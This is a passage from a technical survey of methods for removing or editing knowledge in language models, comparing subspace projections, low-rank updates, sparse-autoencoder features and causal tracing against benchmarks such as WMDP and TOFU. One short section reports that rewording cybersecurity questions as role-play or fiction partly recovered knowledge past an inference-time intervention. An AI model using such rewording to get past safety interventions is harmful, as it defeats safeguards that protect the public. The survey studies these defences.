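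ProFS also works almost as well when half of the pairs have their labels swapped. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its difference, which doesn't change the singular directions. The method therefore finds the directions in which the two kinds of text differ, regardless of which kind is labeled toxic.

### UNLEARN: subtracting a task from the weights

Lizzo and Heck (2025), in *UNLEARN*, look for a task's subspace in the weights instead of the activations. They tested their method on Llama 2 70B, changing only its attention matrices:

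1. **Identify.** Start with a randomly initialised copy of the network and train it on the task one layer at a time. Each trained matrix T has rank at most 16.
2. **Discriminate.** Repeat this for a similar task that the model should keep. From each singular vector of T, subtract its projections onto the other task's singular vectors, then rebuild the matrix as T′.
3. **Remove.** Subtract the result from the original weights.

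If a singular vector of T is (0.8, 0.6) and the similar task uses (1, 0), for example, the second step leaves (0, 0.6). The final weights are

W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T

The method subtracts everything it learned about the task when α = 0, and only the part not shared with the similar task when α = 1.

The main experiment was designed to remove knowledge of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, while preserving plain arithmetic. One baseline, *Knowledge Unlearning*, trains the model to assign lower probability to the unwanted text.

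| Method | GSM8K | Arithmetic | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.3% | 99.1% | 58.3% |
| Knowledge Unlearning | 4.3% | 48.7% | 57.4% |
| UNLEARN, α = 0 | 1.7% | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| UNLEARN, α = 0.75 | 4.5% | 87.8% | 57.9% |
| UNLEARN, α = 1 | 8.7% | 95.6% | 58.2% |

With α = 0, Lizzo and Heck report 96% forgetting, with dissimilar tasks staying within 2.5% of their original scores. Arithmetic, which is similar to the forgotten task, lost more than a third of its score in the same setting. With α = 0.75, they report about 91% forgetting, with the similar task staying within 11% of its original score.

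It is unclear why the subtraction works. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there is no obvious reason for a network that starts from random weights to represent a task along the same directions as the pretrained model. Lizzo and Heck don't explain why the directions should align. Subtracting these matrices lowers the target score, but that is weak evidence that they contain the pretrained model's own version of the task.

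### SCALPEL: learning the smallest change that removes a capability

A more direct approach is to train a low-rank change to the existing weights. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product BA of two thin trainable matrices. If A has two rows, the change has rank at most two.

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, train such a change until the model can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. For each question, the training loss includes

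log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

The aim is to bring this gap to zero, but the loss as written keeps falling if the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. Further terms penalise large weights, favour sparse ones, and penalise changes that the added matrices make to activations on ordinary text.

In Llama 3.2 1B, SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 20 to 43 percentage points on five capabilities, including translation and moral reasoning. Perplexity stayed between 11.1 and 11.2, and the average score on 24 other sets of questions, originally 0.50, stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. The baselines added noise to components chosen with interpretability methods. On a task of working out who received an object, the best baseline lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104, while SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 43 points and barely changed perplexity.

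This comparison favours SCALPEL, because it is the only method that trains its intervention to preserve ordinary text. The test sets are also small, with about 20 to 40 questions each, so SCALPEL's lead over the best baseline on translation (20 points against 18) could come from a single question.

Fu and colleagues argue that capabilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces, partly because weight changes of rank 4 and 8 usually removed less than changes of rank 1 and 2. But a rank-8 matrix can represent any change that a rank-2 matrix can, so its weaker results must come from training or from noise in the small tests. The rank limit of two also applies to each weight matrix separately, and a low-rank weight change doesn't require low-rank activations, as ROME showed. The experiment is better evidence that a low-rank weight change can weaken a capability than that the capability occupies a low-dimensional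 subspace.

### Using the geometry of forget and retain activations

Three methods from 2026 use the subspaces that activations occupy to decide where a weight update may act, which UNLEARN and SCALPEL don't do. NSRU limits which inputs the update responds to, ReGLU limits the directions in which it can change the output, and ZeroUnlearn limits what the new output can be.

| Method | Matrix decomposed | Constraint | Main result | Baseline |
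|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGLU | Weighted difference between the second-moment matrices of forget and retain outputs | Penalty for writing along the main retain directions | WMDP biology falls from 64.7% to 41.8% | VILA: 49.3% |
| NSRU | Inputs from the retain set | The update cannot read the main retain directions | WMDP biology falls from 63.6% to 27.3%, with MMLU at 56.5% | TRU: 26.2%, with MMLU at 28.0% |
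| ZeroUnlearn | Old MLP outputs for the forget set | New outputs must be perpendicular to the old ones | The original answer's score falls to 0% on CounterFact | ROME: 24.4% |

**ReGLU.** Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, choose a starting point for LoRA from a layer's outputs. If C_F and C_R are the second-moment matrices for the forget and retain sets, they take the top eigenvectors of

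(1 − β)C_F − βC_R

These directions are meant to be strong in the forget set and weak in the retain set, but whether they are depends on β. In the earlier example, a shared direction has variance 100 in both kinds of text, while a task direction has variance 1 in task text and 0.01 elsewhere. With β = 0.5, the shared direction scores 0 and the task direction about 0.5. With β = 0.3, the value that worked best in the experiments, the shared direction scores 40 and the task direction 0.7. The starting directions may therefore include many that are strong in both sets.

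The second part of ReGLU partly corrects this. It adds ‖BᵀU‖² to the training loss, where the columns of U are the main directions of the retain outputs. This penalty discourages the update from changing outputs along these directions. On Zephyr-7B, the average WMDP score on biology and cybersecurity fell from 47.7% to 39.9% with the starting point alone, 40.4% with the penalty alone, and 35.1% with both.

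ReGLU's main baseline, VILA, also starts LoRA from a chosen point, but selects it by estimating which weights matter most for the forget set. ReGLU did better on biology, while VILA did slightly better on cybersecurity (26.9% against ReGLU's 28.4%, where lower is better). The comparison included only models that kept at least 95% of their original MMLU score.

**NSRU.** Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, collect the inputs to each attention matrix on the retain set. They keep enough singular directions for 90% of the energy among the components they compute, up to a maximum of 128, and use the update

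ΔW = s·BA(I − UUᵀ)

where s is a constant and the columns of U are the kept directions. An input that lies entirely in the retain subspace produces no change, much as in AlphaEdit. Training rewards a prepared refusal, penalises the old answer and preserves answers on the retain set.

NSRU beats the baselines in the table almost entirely on general ability, since their MMLU scores fell close to chance. Those low scores may partly reflect the settings used for the baselines. One baseline, gradient difference, left Zephyr-7B with an MMLU score of 26.9% here, but Xiao and colleagues found a version that kept at least 95% of the same model's original score. That version removed much less knowledge, with WMDP biology still at 58.0%.

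The projection also contributes less to preserving knowledge in NSRU than ordinary training on the retain set does. Ju and colleagues removed parts of NSRU in experiments on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors, and measured how closely answers on the retain set matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the projection lowered this score from 0.96 to 0.90, while removing ordinary training on the retain set lowered it to 0.30 even with the projection in place. One likely reason is that NSRU estimates the subspace from a single token per example, which leaves activations at other tokens less protected.

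*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the forget set and a sample of general text. It computes the singular vectors V of the MLP's old outputs for the facts to be removed, then multiplies the weights by a matrix D = PD̃, where P = I − VVᵀ projects out these vectors. A closed-form solution for D moves the outputs for these facts towards an end-of-text token while keeping other outputs close to their old values.

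The projection guarantees that the new outputs are perpendicular to the old ones. But it acts on every output of the edited layer, so outputs for unrelated text also lose their components along the old outputs' directions. This loss is small for 50 facts, which take up at most 50 of several thousand dimensions, but large for thousands of facts. For larger sets, Lin and colleagues therefore use a variant that replaces the strict perpendicularity requirement with a penalty and restricts the update as AlphaEdit does.

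Using the variant to remove 1,000 CounterFact facts from Llama 3.2 3B lowered the score for the original answer from 22.1% to 0%, and to 5.1% on paraphrased prompts. AlphaEdit lowered these scores to 1.4% and 10.2%. The variant did more damage to neighbouring facts, whose score fell from 20.6% to 12.4%, compared with 15.7% for AlphaEdit. On ZsRE, the variant lowered the original answers' score only from 33.8% to 25.3%.

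An edit can make the new outputs perpendicular to the old ones without removing information. For example, if it rotated every old output into an unused part of the space, the new outputs would be as easy to tell apart from one another as the old ones were. ZeroUnlearn avoids this by giving all the facts the same target, but that removes information only at the edited layers, and other paths through the model may still carry it.

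### Rewriting a fact to a refusal

An ordinary editing method can also serve for unlearning if the new answer is "I don't know". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, compared five editors with four unlearning methods in this way. They scored how much the answers overlapped with the correct ones, so a good method has a low score on the forget set and a high score on the retain set. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

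| Method | World facts: forget | World facts: retain | Contract facts: forget | Contract facts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The model learned the world facts in pretraining and the contract facts in fine-tuning. AlphaEdit and WISE (an editor that stores its changes in a separate copy of some weights) beat the unlearning methods on world facts but not on contract facts. The two sets also differ in content. The contract questions all concern invented sales and employment contracts, so the retained facts closely resemble the forgotten ones, which may explain AlphaEdit's poor retain score.

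ROME destroyed the answers the model was supposed to keep in both cases, as one might expect from many separate updates. Different questions can share the same refusal, so Li and colleagues combined several questions into one edit. With fewer edits, ROME and MEMIT outperformed the unlearning methods.

A model can refuse to give an answer it still has, so a refusal is poor evidence of removal. Ju and colleagues showed this with fine-tuning rather than an editor. When they used NSRU to train a model to refuse, but did not penalise the old answers, its responses closely matched the prepared refusals. But its *extraction strength*, which measures how much of the end of an answer the model can complete exactly, was still 0.83, compared with 0.96 before unlearning. With the penalty, extraction strength fell to 0.

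### Why similar tasks are the hard case

Two tasks can be hard to separate because their activations share directions. Suppose activations for the task to forget point along (3, 1), and activations for the task to keep lie along the first axis. Deleting the direction (3, 1) removes 90% of the squared length of the kept task's activations. Protecting the first axis avoids this, but leaves only 10% of the squared length of the forgotten task's activations for the update to use.

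As with protected directions in knowledge editing, an update can still make the full change through the second axis. But the disturbance to other text that uses this axis is then ten times as large as the smallest unprotected update would cause. If the retain set doesn't include such text, neither the training nor the projection will prevent the damage.

SCALPEL's results suggest that this overlap is common. The weight changes that removed related capabilities resembled each other, with language tasks forming one cluster and reasoning tasks another. An average over 24 sets of questions can hide damage to related capabilities, because a 24-point loss on one set lowers the average by only one point.

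Tasks can also depend on each other. Lizzo and Heck managed to remove word problems while mostly keeping arithmetic, but they couldn't do the reverse. When they tried to remove arithmetic with α = 0, it fell to 2.8%, but word problems also fell, to 8.7%. With α = 1, word problems stayed at 46.1%, but arithmetic stayed at 82.5%. Lizzo and Heck suggest that one subspace contains the other. A simpler explanation is that solving word problems requires arithmetic, in which case no choice of subspace could remove arithmetic and leave word problems intact.

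Hazardous knowledge may depend on ordinary science in the same way, so tests on closely related harmless subjects reveal the most about side effects. When Ju and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge with NSRU, the overall MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points, but accuracy on the subjects closest to cybersecurity fell by 3 points, from 55.3% to 52.3%.

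## Can knowledge be removed feature by feature?

Deleting a subspace also deletes anything harmless that lies in it. A more precise approach is to find the individual neurons or SAE features that represent the unwanted knowledge and change only those. This works well for some concepts. In one experiment, an edit cut Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on questions about golf to 4% of its original level and left its MMLU score unchanged. The approach works poorly when the SAE has no feature for the target, or when harmless text uses the same features. The choice of features can also matter less than it seems. In one model, suppressing random directions had about two thirds of the effect of suppressing selected ones.

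### Scoring neurons and features

Most of these methods run the model on a forget set and a retain set, look for units that are active on the first and quiet on the second, and then silence, reverse or delete them. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, did this with neurons. Each neuron received the score

score = A_forget / (A_retain + ε)

where A is its average absolute activation on each set and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They deleted the highest-scoring 2% of MLP neurons by setting the weights into and out of them to zero, then recomputed the scores and repeated. Recomputing helps because other neurons can take over the work of the deleted ones.

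Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove the ability to predict computer code from OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model. Accuracy on other text fell by 5% when they cut accuracy on code by about 35%, and by 20% when they cut it by 80%. Removing Python while keeping code in general was harder. The method also worked less well on Pythia models, which were trained without *dropout* (switching off random neurons during training). They didn't run a relearning test, because retraining large models is expensive.

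Other methods rank units by the difference between the two averages, which can reverse the order given by the ratio. A neuron that averages 0.2 on the forget set and 0.01 on the retain set has a ratio of 20 but a difference of 0.19. A neuron that averages 5 and 3 has a ratio of about 1.7 and a difference of 2. Ranking by ratio puts the first neuron higher, though it may have too little effect to matter, while ranking by difference puts the second higher, though it is also highly active on the retain set.

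### The first SAE experiments

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) applied the recipe to SAE features in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, it used only those that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, to exclude lucky guesses. That left 172 questions for Gemma 2B and, according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, 522 for Gemma 2 2B. Results on these subsets aren't comparable with accuracy on the full benchmark.

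One feature in Gemma 2B fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. It also fires on a multiple-choice question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, mainly on the correct option, A. Setting the feature to zero wherever it fired left the probability of A above 99%, and setting it to −5 changed little. At about −20, the model gave a wrong option, C, more than 99% probability, while its loss on ordinary text barely rose.

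Farrell and colleagues concluded that negative values are necessary, but they don't establish why zero fails. Redundancy is a likely reason, since the rest of the activation can still supply the answer. A negative value does more than remove the feature. If a feature with direction d has the value 4, setting it to zero subtracts 4d, while setting it to −20 subtracts 24d. The highest value of this feature on the biology text was about 11, so a value of −20 pushes the activation further than the feature normally would, and in the opposite direction. The model's confidence in C suggests that the intervention steered it to a wrong answer, because a model that had only lost the knowledge would be more likely to spread its probability across the options.

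A control experiment gave mixed evidence on whether the features' own directions matter. Farrell and colleagues kept the original features as triggers but replaced their directions with those of randomly chosen features. This removed much less knowledge in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2B, it worked about as well as the original directions, so the SAE may mainly have detected biology text and disrupted whatever the model was doing.

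They compared their method with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method introduced alongside WMDP. RMU fine-tunes weights in a few layers to minimise

‖h_f − c‖² + α‖h_r − h_r⁰‖²

where h_f and h_r are activations on forget and retain text, c is a long random vector, and h_r⁰ is the original model's activation on the retain text. The first term replaces whatever the model computes about the forget text with a meaningless vector, and the second keeps other activations in place.

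Changing 10 to 50 features in Gemma 2 2B lowered biology accuracy about as much as RMU did. It lowered accuracy on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but raised the loss on web text less. As a side effect, RMU raised the share of questions that Gemma 2B answered with "A" from 25% to 62%.

### PISCES: editing features inside the weights

Farrell and colleagues' method leaves the weights unchanged. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced PISCES, which edits features inside the MLP weights. Since an MLP's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' fixed output vectors, which are stored in the down-projection, Gur-Arieh and colleagues use an SAE trained on the outputs to decompose the vectors themselves. PISCES has five steps:

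1. **Find the concept's features.** Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes. A feature for Harry Potter promotes "Hogwarts" and "Weasley". A person then rejects features that also promote unrelated words, and a test on MMLU questions rejects those whose removal does general damage.
2. **Decompose** every neuron's vector into features.
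3. **Select neurons** in which a chosen feature has at least a fraction τ of its highest value in any neuron.
4. **Reverse the feature** in those neurons by setting it to −μ times that highest value.
5. **Rebuild** the vectors and put them back into the weights.

Suppose a feature's highest value is 4 and one neuron's vector has a value of 3. With τ = 0.5 and μ = 10, the neuron qualifies and its value becomes −40. The neuron used to promote the concept and now strongly suppresses it, so PISCES, like the clamping in Gemma 2B, does more than erase the concept.

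Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested eleven concepts, including baseball, guns and ancient Rome, with 50 open-ended questions on each. They tried 100 settings per method. The baselines included ELM, which trains a LoRA update to change the model's output probabilities. All scores are percentages of the original model's score:

| Model | Method | Erased concept (lower is better) | Similar subjects | MMLU |
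|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5% | 40.1% | 57.0% |
| | ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% |
| | RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% |
| | PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 92.8% |
| | AlphaEdit | 73.6% | 77.2% | 80.7% |
| | ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% |
| | RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| | PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% |

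On Gemma, PISCES had the best balance of removal and preservation. On Llama, its lead over RMU on these three tests was well within the margin of error, but the two methods differed more in robustness. In a relearning test, accuracy on the erased concepts returned to 65% of its original level after PISCES and to 93% after RMU.

The edited models' answers suggest that PISCES partly works by blocking vocabulary. After golf was removed, Gemma answered a question about the part of a golf course that contains the cup by describing the pockets of a pool table. After gambling was removed, it wrote about "legal grabbing". This would be expected, because PISCES chooses features by the words they promote. A model that can't produce the word "golf" will fail many questions about golf even if it still stores the facts.

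### SSPU: features as a guide for fine-tuning

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to guide weight training instead of editing the features directly. The method, SSPU, first selects two groups of features. From the features with a high forget-to-retain ratio, it takes those most active on the forget text as the relevant group. The irrelevant group contains the features least active on that text. The feature directions in each group span a subspace, and the columns of U_rel (relevant) and U_irr (irrelevant) are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspaces.

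Training then changes RMU's loss in two ways. It projects the random target c onto the irrelevant subspace, so that forget activations move towards directions that have little to do with the topic. It also adds the penalty

λ‖(I − U_rel U_relᵀ)(p − p₀)‖²

where p − p₀ is the change in the weights. This discourages changes outside the relevant subspace.

That subspace can be wide. Wang and colleagues used 1,024 features, which can span up to 44% of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. Their procedure makes directions perpendicular only within each subspace, so it doesn't guarantee that the relevant and irrelevant subspaces are perpendicular to each other, as they describe them.

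On Gemma 2 2B, they report:

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 39.8% |
| One SAE feature, strength −200 | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 42.1% |

RMU and SSPU both brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the gap between them is weak evidence that SSPU removed more knowledge. The single-feature baseline is also weak because its formula adds the same vector to every activation, whereas Farrell and colleagues intervened only where a feature fired. That probably explains why the baseline destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic.

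### Do the selected features matter?

In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) compared selected features with random ones. They trained LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, to shrink the components of its activations along 64 directions in each of three layers. Other terms in the loss protected general knowledge.

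| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| SAE features selected on the forget set | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Suppressing the selected features lowered cybersecurity accuracy most, but also did the most general damage. At this suppression strength, the model gave empty answers to 91% of open-ended cybersecurity prompts with the selected features and 90% with random directions. Much of the fall in multiple-choice accuracy may therefore reflect general damage to the model. With weaker suppression, accuracy over three training runs was almost the same for the selected features (41.2%) and random directions (41.1%).

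Feature selection looked better in a follow-up with a new SAE at a single layer. Accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 42.6% for random directions, at a similar MMLU score. But the share of the model's open-ended answers that were valid fell from 92% to 40%, and the follow-up was a single training run. Seo and Kim adapted their feature selection from SSPU but used a different loss and a different type of model, so their results don't directly test SSPU.

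A general problem with turning features into a subspace is that suppressing a feature's direction can change how the model processes harmless text on which the feature never fires. This happens because the activation may still have a component along that direction even when the feature is inactive.

### Contrastive SAEs: training the dictionary to separate

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that ordinary SAEs are poorly suited to narrow targets, such as one person's details. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts, and the errors in rebuilding them are uncorrelated too, the reconstruction loss is

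E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + …

where Eⱼ is the average squared length of concept j's contribution and Cⱼ is the fraction of it that the SAE captures. If background structure has 329 times the energy of the target, capturing one more percent of the background reduces the loss by 3.29 units. Capturing the whole target reduces it by only 1.

The figure of 329 comes from Qwen2.5 1.5B, where Zehavi and colleagues compared the variance along the top three principal components of background activations with the variance of the forget activations after removing those components. The method itself produces part of the gap, because removing the three largest directions would reduce the variance of almost any set of activations. However, they report a far smaller gap for a random split of the same data.

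Their solution adds a *contrastive* term to SAE training. They write many versions of the text about each author to be forgotten, using paraphrases, new formats and translation into other languages and back. For each token, the added loss is

−log(A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻))

A⁺ is a sum that grows as the token's features become more similar to those of other tokens about the same author. A⁻ is the same sum for tokens from background text. Minimising the loss gives texts about one author similar features and makes those features rare elsewhere. In the full method, a separate block of features handles what all texts share, and only the remaining features are candidates for removal. (Zehavi and colleagues call this method SCALPEL, but it is unrelated to Fu and colleagues' method of the same name.)

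The five most selective features per author were on average 1.9 times as active on that author as on background text in an ordinary SAE. The ratio was 4.0 with the contrastive term and 24.5 with the separate block as well. The table shows the best result each method reached on TOFU during tuning, measured as the average probability of correct answers the model should keep minus that of answers it should forget:

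| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Contrastive SAE | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Contrastive SAE, separate block | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Contrastive training makes SAE features competitive with fine-tuning, but not better. The separate block made features six times as selective without improving the margin, so the selectivity score doesn't capture everything that matters for removal. Zehavi and colleagues mention one candidate for what it leaves out, the feature's direction.

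Contrastive features are also less clear evidence about the model. An ordinary SAE is trained without labels for which texts to forget, whereas a contrastive SAE is trained on those labels and so partly acts as a classifier. Several forgotten authors shared the same features, even though TOFU's authors are fictional and were split at random into forgotten and retained sets. Since training doesn't encourage the SAE to use different features for different forgotten authors, some of the shared features may only detect membership of the forget set.

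### Reconstruction error

An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, and the error can do damage of its own. Zehavi and colleagues found that replacing activations with their reconstructions hurt performance on retained and general text before they had removed any feature. They therefore leave the original activation in place and subtract only the selected features:

h′ = h − α(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)

Here z₁, z₂, … are the values of the selected features and d₁, d₂, … are their directions. SSPU avoids the error because it uses the SAE only to find directions. PISCES can't avoid it entirely because it rebuilds the vectors it edits, which makes the error part of the weights. PISCES limits the damage by editing only the neurons that pass the threshold τ.

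Reconstruction error can also distort comparisons between SAEs. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) suppressed features in SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 dictionary entries. They then divided the rise in loss on the TOFU authors to be forgotten by the rise on those to be retained. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, this ratio rose from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama 3.2 1B, but fell from 2.3 to 2.0 in GPT-2 Small.

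Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries separate forget and retain features better in larger models, but lower reconstruction error could explain part of the improvement. They measured separation by dividing the rise in loss on forgotten authors by the rise on retained ones. Because they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction and compared its loss with the original model's, reconstruction error adds to both numbers. Suppose that suppressing the features raises the loss by 1 on forgotten authors and 0.1 on retained ones, a ratio of 10. If reconstruction error adds 5 to each, the ratio falls to 6/5.1, or 1.2. Larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations more accurately, so the ratio could rise even if the features were no better separated. In GPT-2 Large, it jumped from 1.1 to 4.3 between 8,000 and 16,000 dictionary entries, while the overlap between forget and retain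 features fell only gradually.

### Split, shared and missing features

SAEs often divide one subject among several features, which is called *feature splitting*. In the SAE that Wang and colleagues used, the features most active on cybersecurity text include one for cyber threats, one for explicit mentions of digital security, and one for data security and encryption. Removing only one leaves the others in place, and the side effects add up as more are removed. In the PISCES experiments on Gemma, concepts with more selected features tended to lose more general ability. Removing guns took 17 features and lowered the MMLU score to 85% of its original level. This pattern is only approximate, since removing baseball took 13 features and barely reduced general ability.

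Harmless text may depend on the same features as harmful knowledge. The list of cybersecurity features includes national security, safety in general and "references to technology". Farrell and colleagues discarded features that fired on more than about 1% of retain tokens, but their retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles. A feature for secure web connections could be rare there but essential for ordinary programming. PISCES relies on human inspection to reject such features. Contrastive training discourages them, but only if the background text contains the harmless uses.

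Sometimes the dictionary has no feature for the target. For uranium, all seven features that PISCES selected represented nuclear topics more broadly, and the model kept 37% of its accuracy on uranium questions. For Harry Potter, whose features matched the concept, it kept 4.5%. Across the eleven concepts, the model tended to keep less accuracy when the features matched the concept better (correlation −0.72). A contrastive SAE can learn a missing feature, but it needs many texts about each target, and forgetting another group of authors currently requires retraining the SAE or adding a second one.

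### Changing activations or changing weights

When features are clamped during inference, the SAE uses the whole residual stream activation to detect whether a feature is present, and the intervention does nothing if it isn't. A weight edit can't easily match this advantage. PISCES, for example, changes what individual neurons write, so the change applies whenever one of those neurons fires, on any subject. Unlike a linear projection, clamping can't be folded into the weights, because acting only when a feature fires makes it nonlinear.

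An operator can also adjust the strength of an inference-time intervention without retraining, but the SAE has to run alongside the model. PISCES and SSPU need the SAE only while making the edit. If a suitable SAE already exists, PISCES uses about a fifth as much computation as RMU on Gemma.

Rewording a question can defeat an inference-time intervention even when the user can't remove the intervention. Wang and colleagues rewrote the cybersecurity questions as role-play, fiction or hypothetical scenarios. Accuracy with the single-feature intervention rose from 30% to between 33% and 42%, while accuracy with SSPU stayed at or below 25%. Farrell and colleagues recommend their method only for models that users reach through an API, because the weights still contain the knowledge. Editing the weights removes that weakness, but the partial recovery after PISCES shows that an edit can also leave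 much of the knowledge behind.

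## Does locating knowledge make an edit more precise?

Tracing a fact to a particular layer barely helps predict how well an edit at that layer will work. This contradicts the simplest form of the assumption behind locate-then-edit methods, that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Location seems to matter more for how thoroughly an edit replaces the old answer, though the evidence is mixed. Side effects also depend on geometry, because changing one subspace affects whatever overlaps with it.

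### Causal tracing and edit success

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer by *causal tracing*, the noise-and-restore test described earlier. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the result as the share of the lost probability that comes back:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

In one of their examples, the probability of "Seattle" as the Space Needle's city was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect at those layers would be 0.54.

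Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing also works for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

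The 94.7% figure probably overstates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance must come from the gap between the last layer and the others. That also left little variance for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with two forms of fine-tuning, with MEMIT, and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

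Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where information is during a normal run, not where a change would alter the answer. Tracing did help choose the token, since ROME works better at the subject's last token than elsewhere.

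Later studies suggest that causal tracing is less useful for single facts than on average, where its results can help show where to edit in some models. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the correlation between average tracing scores and average edit success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. In models that process speech as well as text, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses layers using the gradients for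 the old and new answers rather than tracing.

### Where the model looks a fact up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) replies that Hase and colleagues tested the wrong kind of localization. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues argue that this favours components that extract a fact from the residual stream and turn it into an answer. Changing those components may block one route to the answer while leaving the fact available through others. They propose editing the MLPs that first look up the fact and add it to the subject's vector.

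They found these MLPs in two ways. For a set of 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports, they trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict the athlete's sport, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such classifiers, so they used patching to find the components that affect the answer directly, and then the MLPs that affect it through those components.

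Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen components of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to give new answers for 16 or 64 facts. The competing choices of components had the same number of trainable parameters, apart from baselines such as training the whole model. Three tests on the athletes favoured the lookup MLPs:

- When the question became multiple-choice, the edited model gave the new answer over 40% more often than with any other choice of components.
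- After edits guided by causal tracing, a linear classifier could still read the athlete's original sport from early layers almost every time. Lookup edits left the least of this information.
- After retraining on half of the original facts, the model recovered about 20% of the other half with lookup edits and up to 63% with tracing-based edits.

The second test somewhat favours the lookup edits because Guo and colleagues chose the layers with the same kind of classifier that the test uses, but the multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem. On CounterFact, lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, and they disturbed neighbouring facts slightly less. But when the edit changed the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of components did about equally well.

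These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Editing any of many layers can change the answer to a prompt, but a change made before the fact enters the residual stream should affect every later component that reads it. Guo and colleagues picked one set of layers for the whole athlete dataset, so their experiment supports targeting the right stage of recall but is not evidence for locating each fact separately.

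### Planting knowledge in known weights

When a localization method doesn't make an edit more precise, the method may have found the wrong weights. Two groups avoided this problem by training knowledge into weights they had chosen in advance, and they reached different conclusions.

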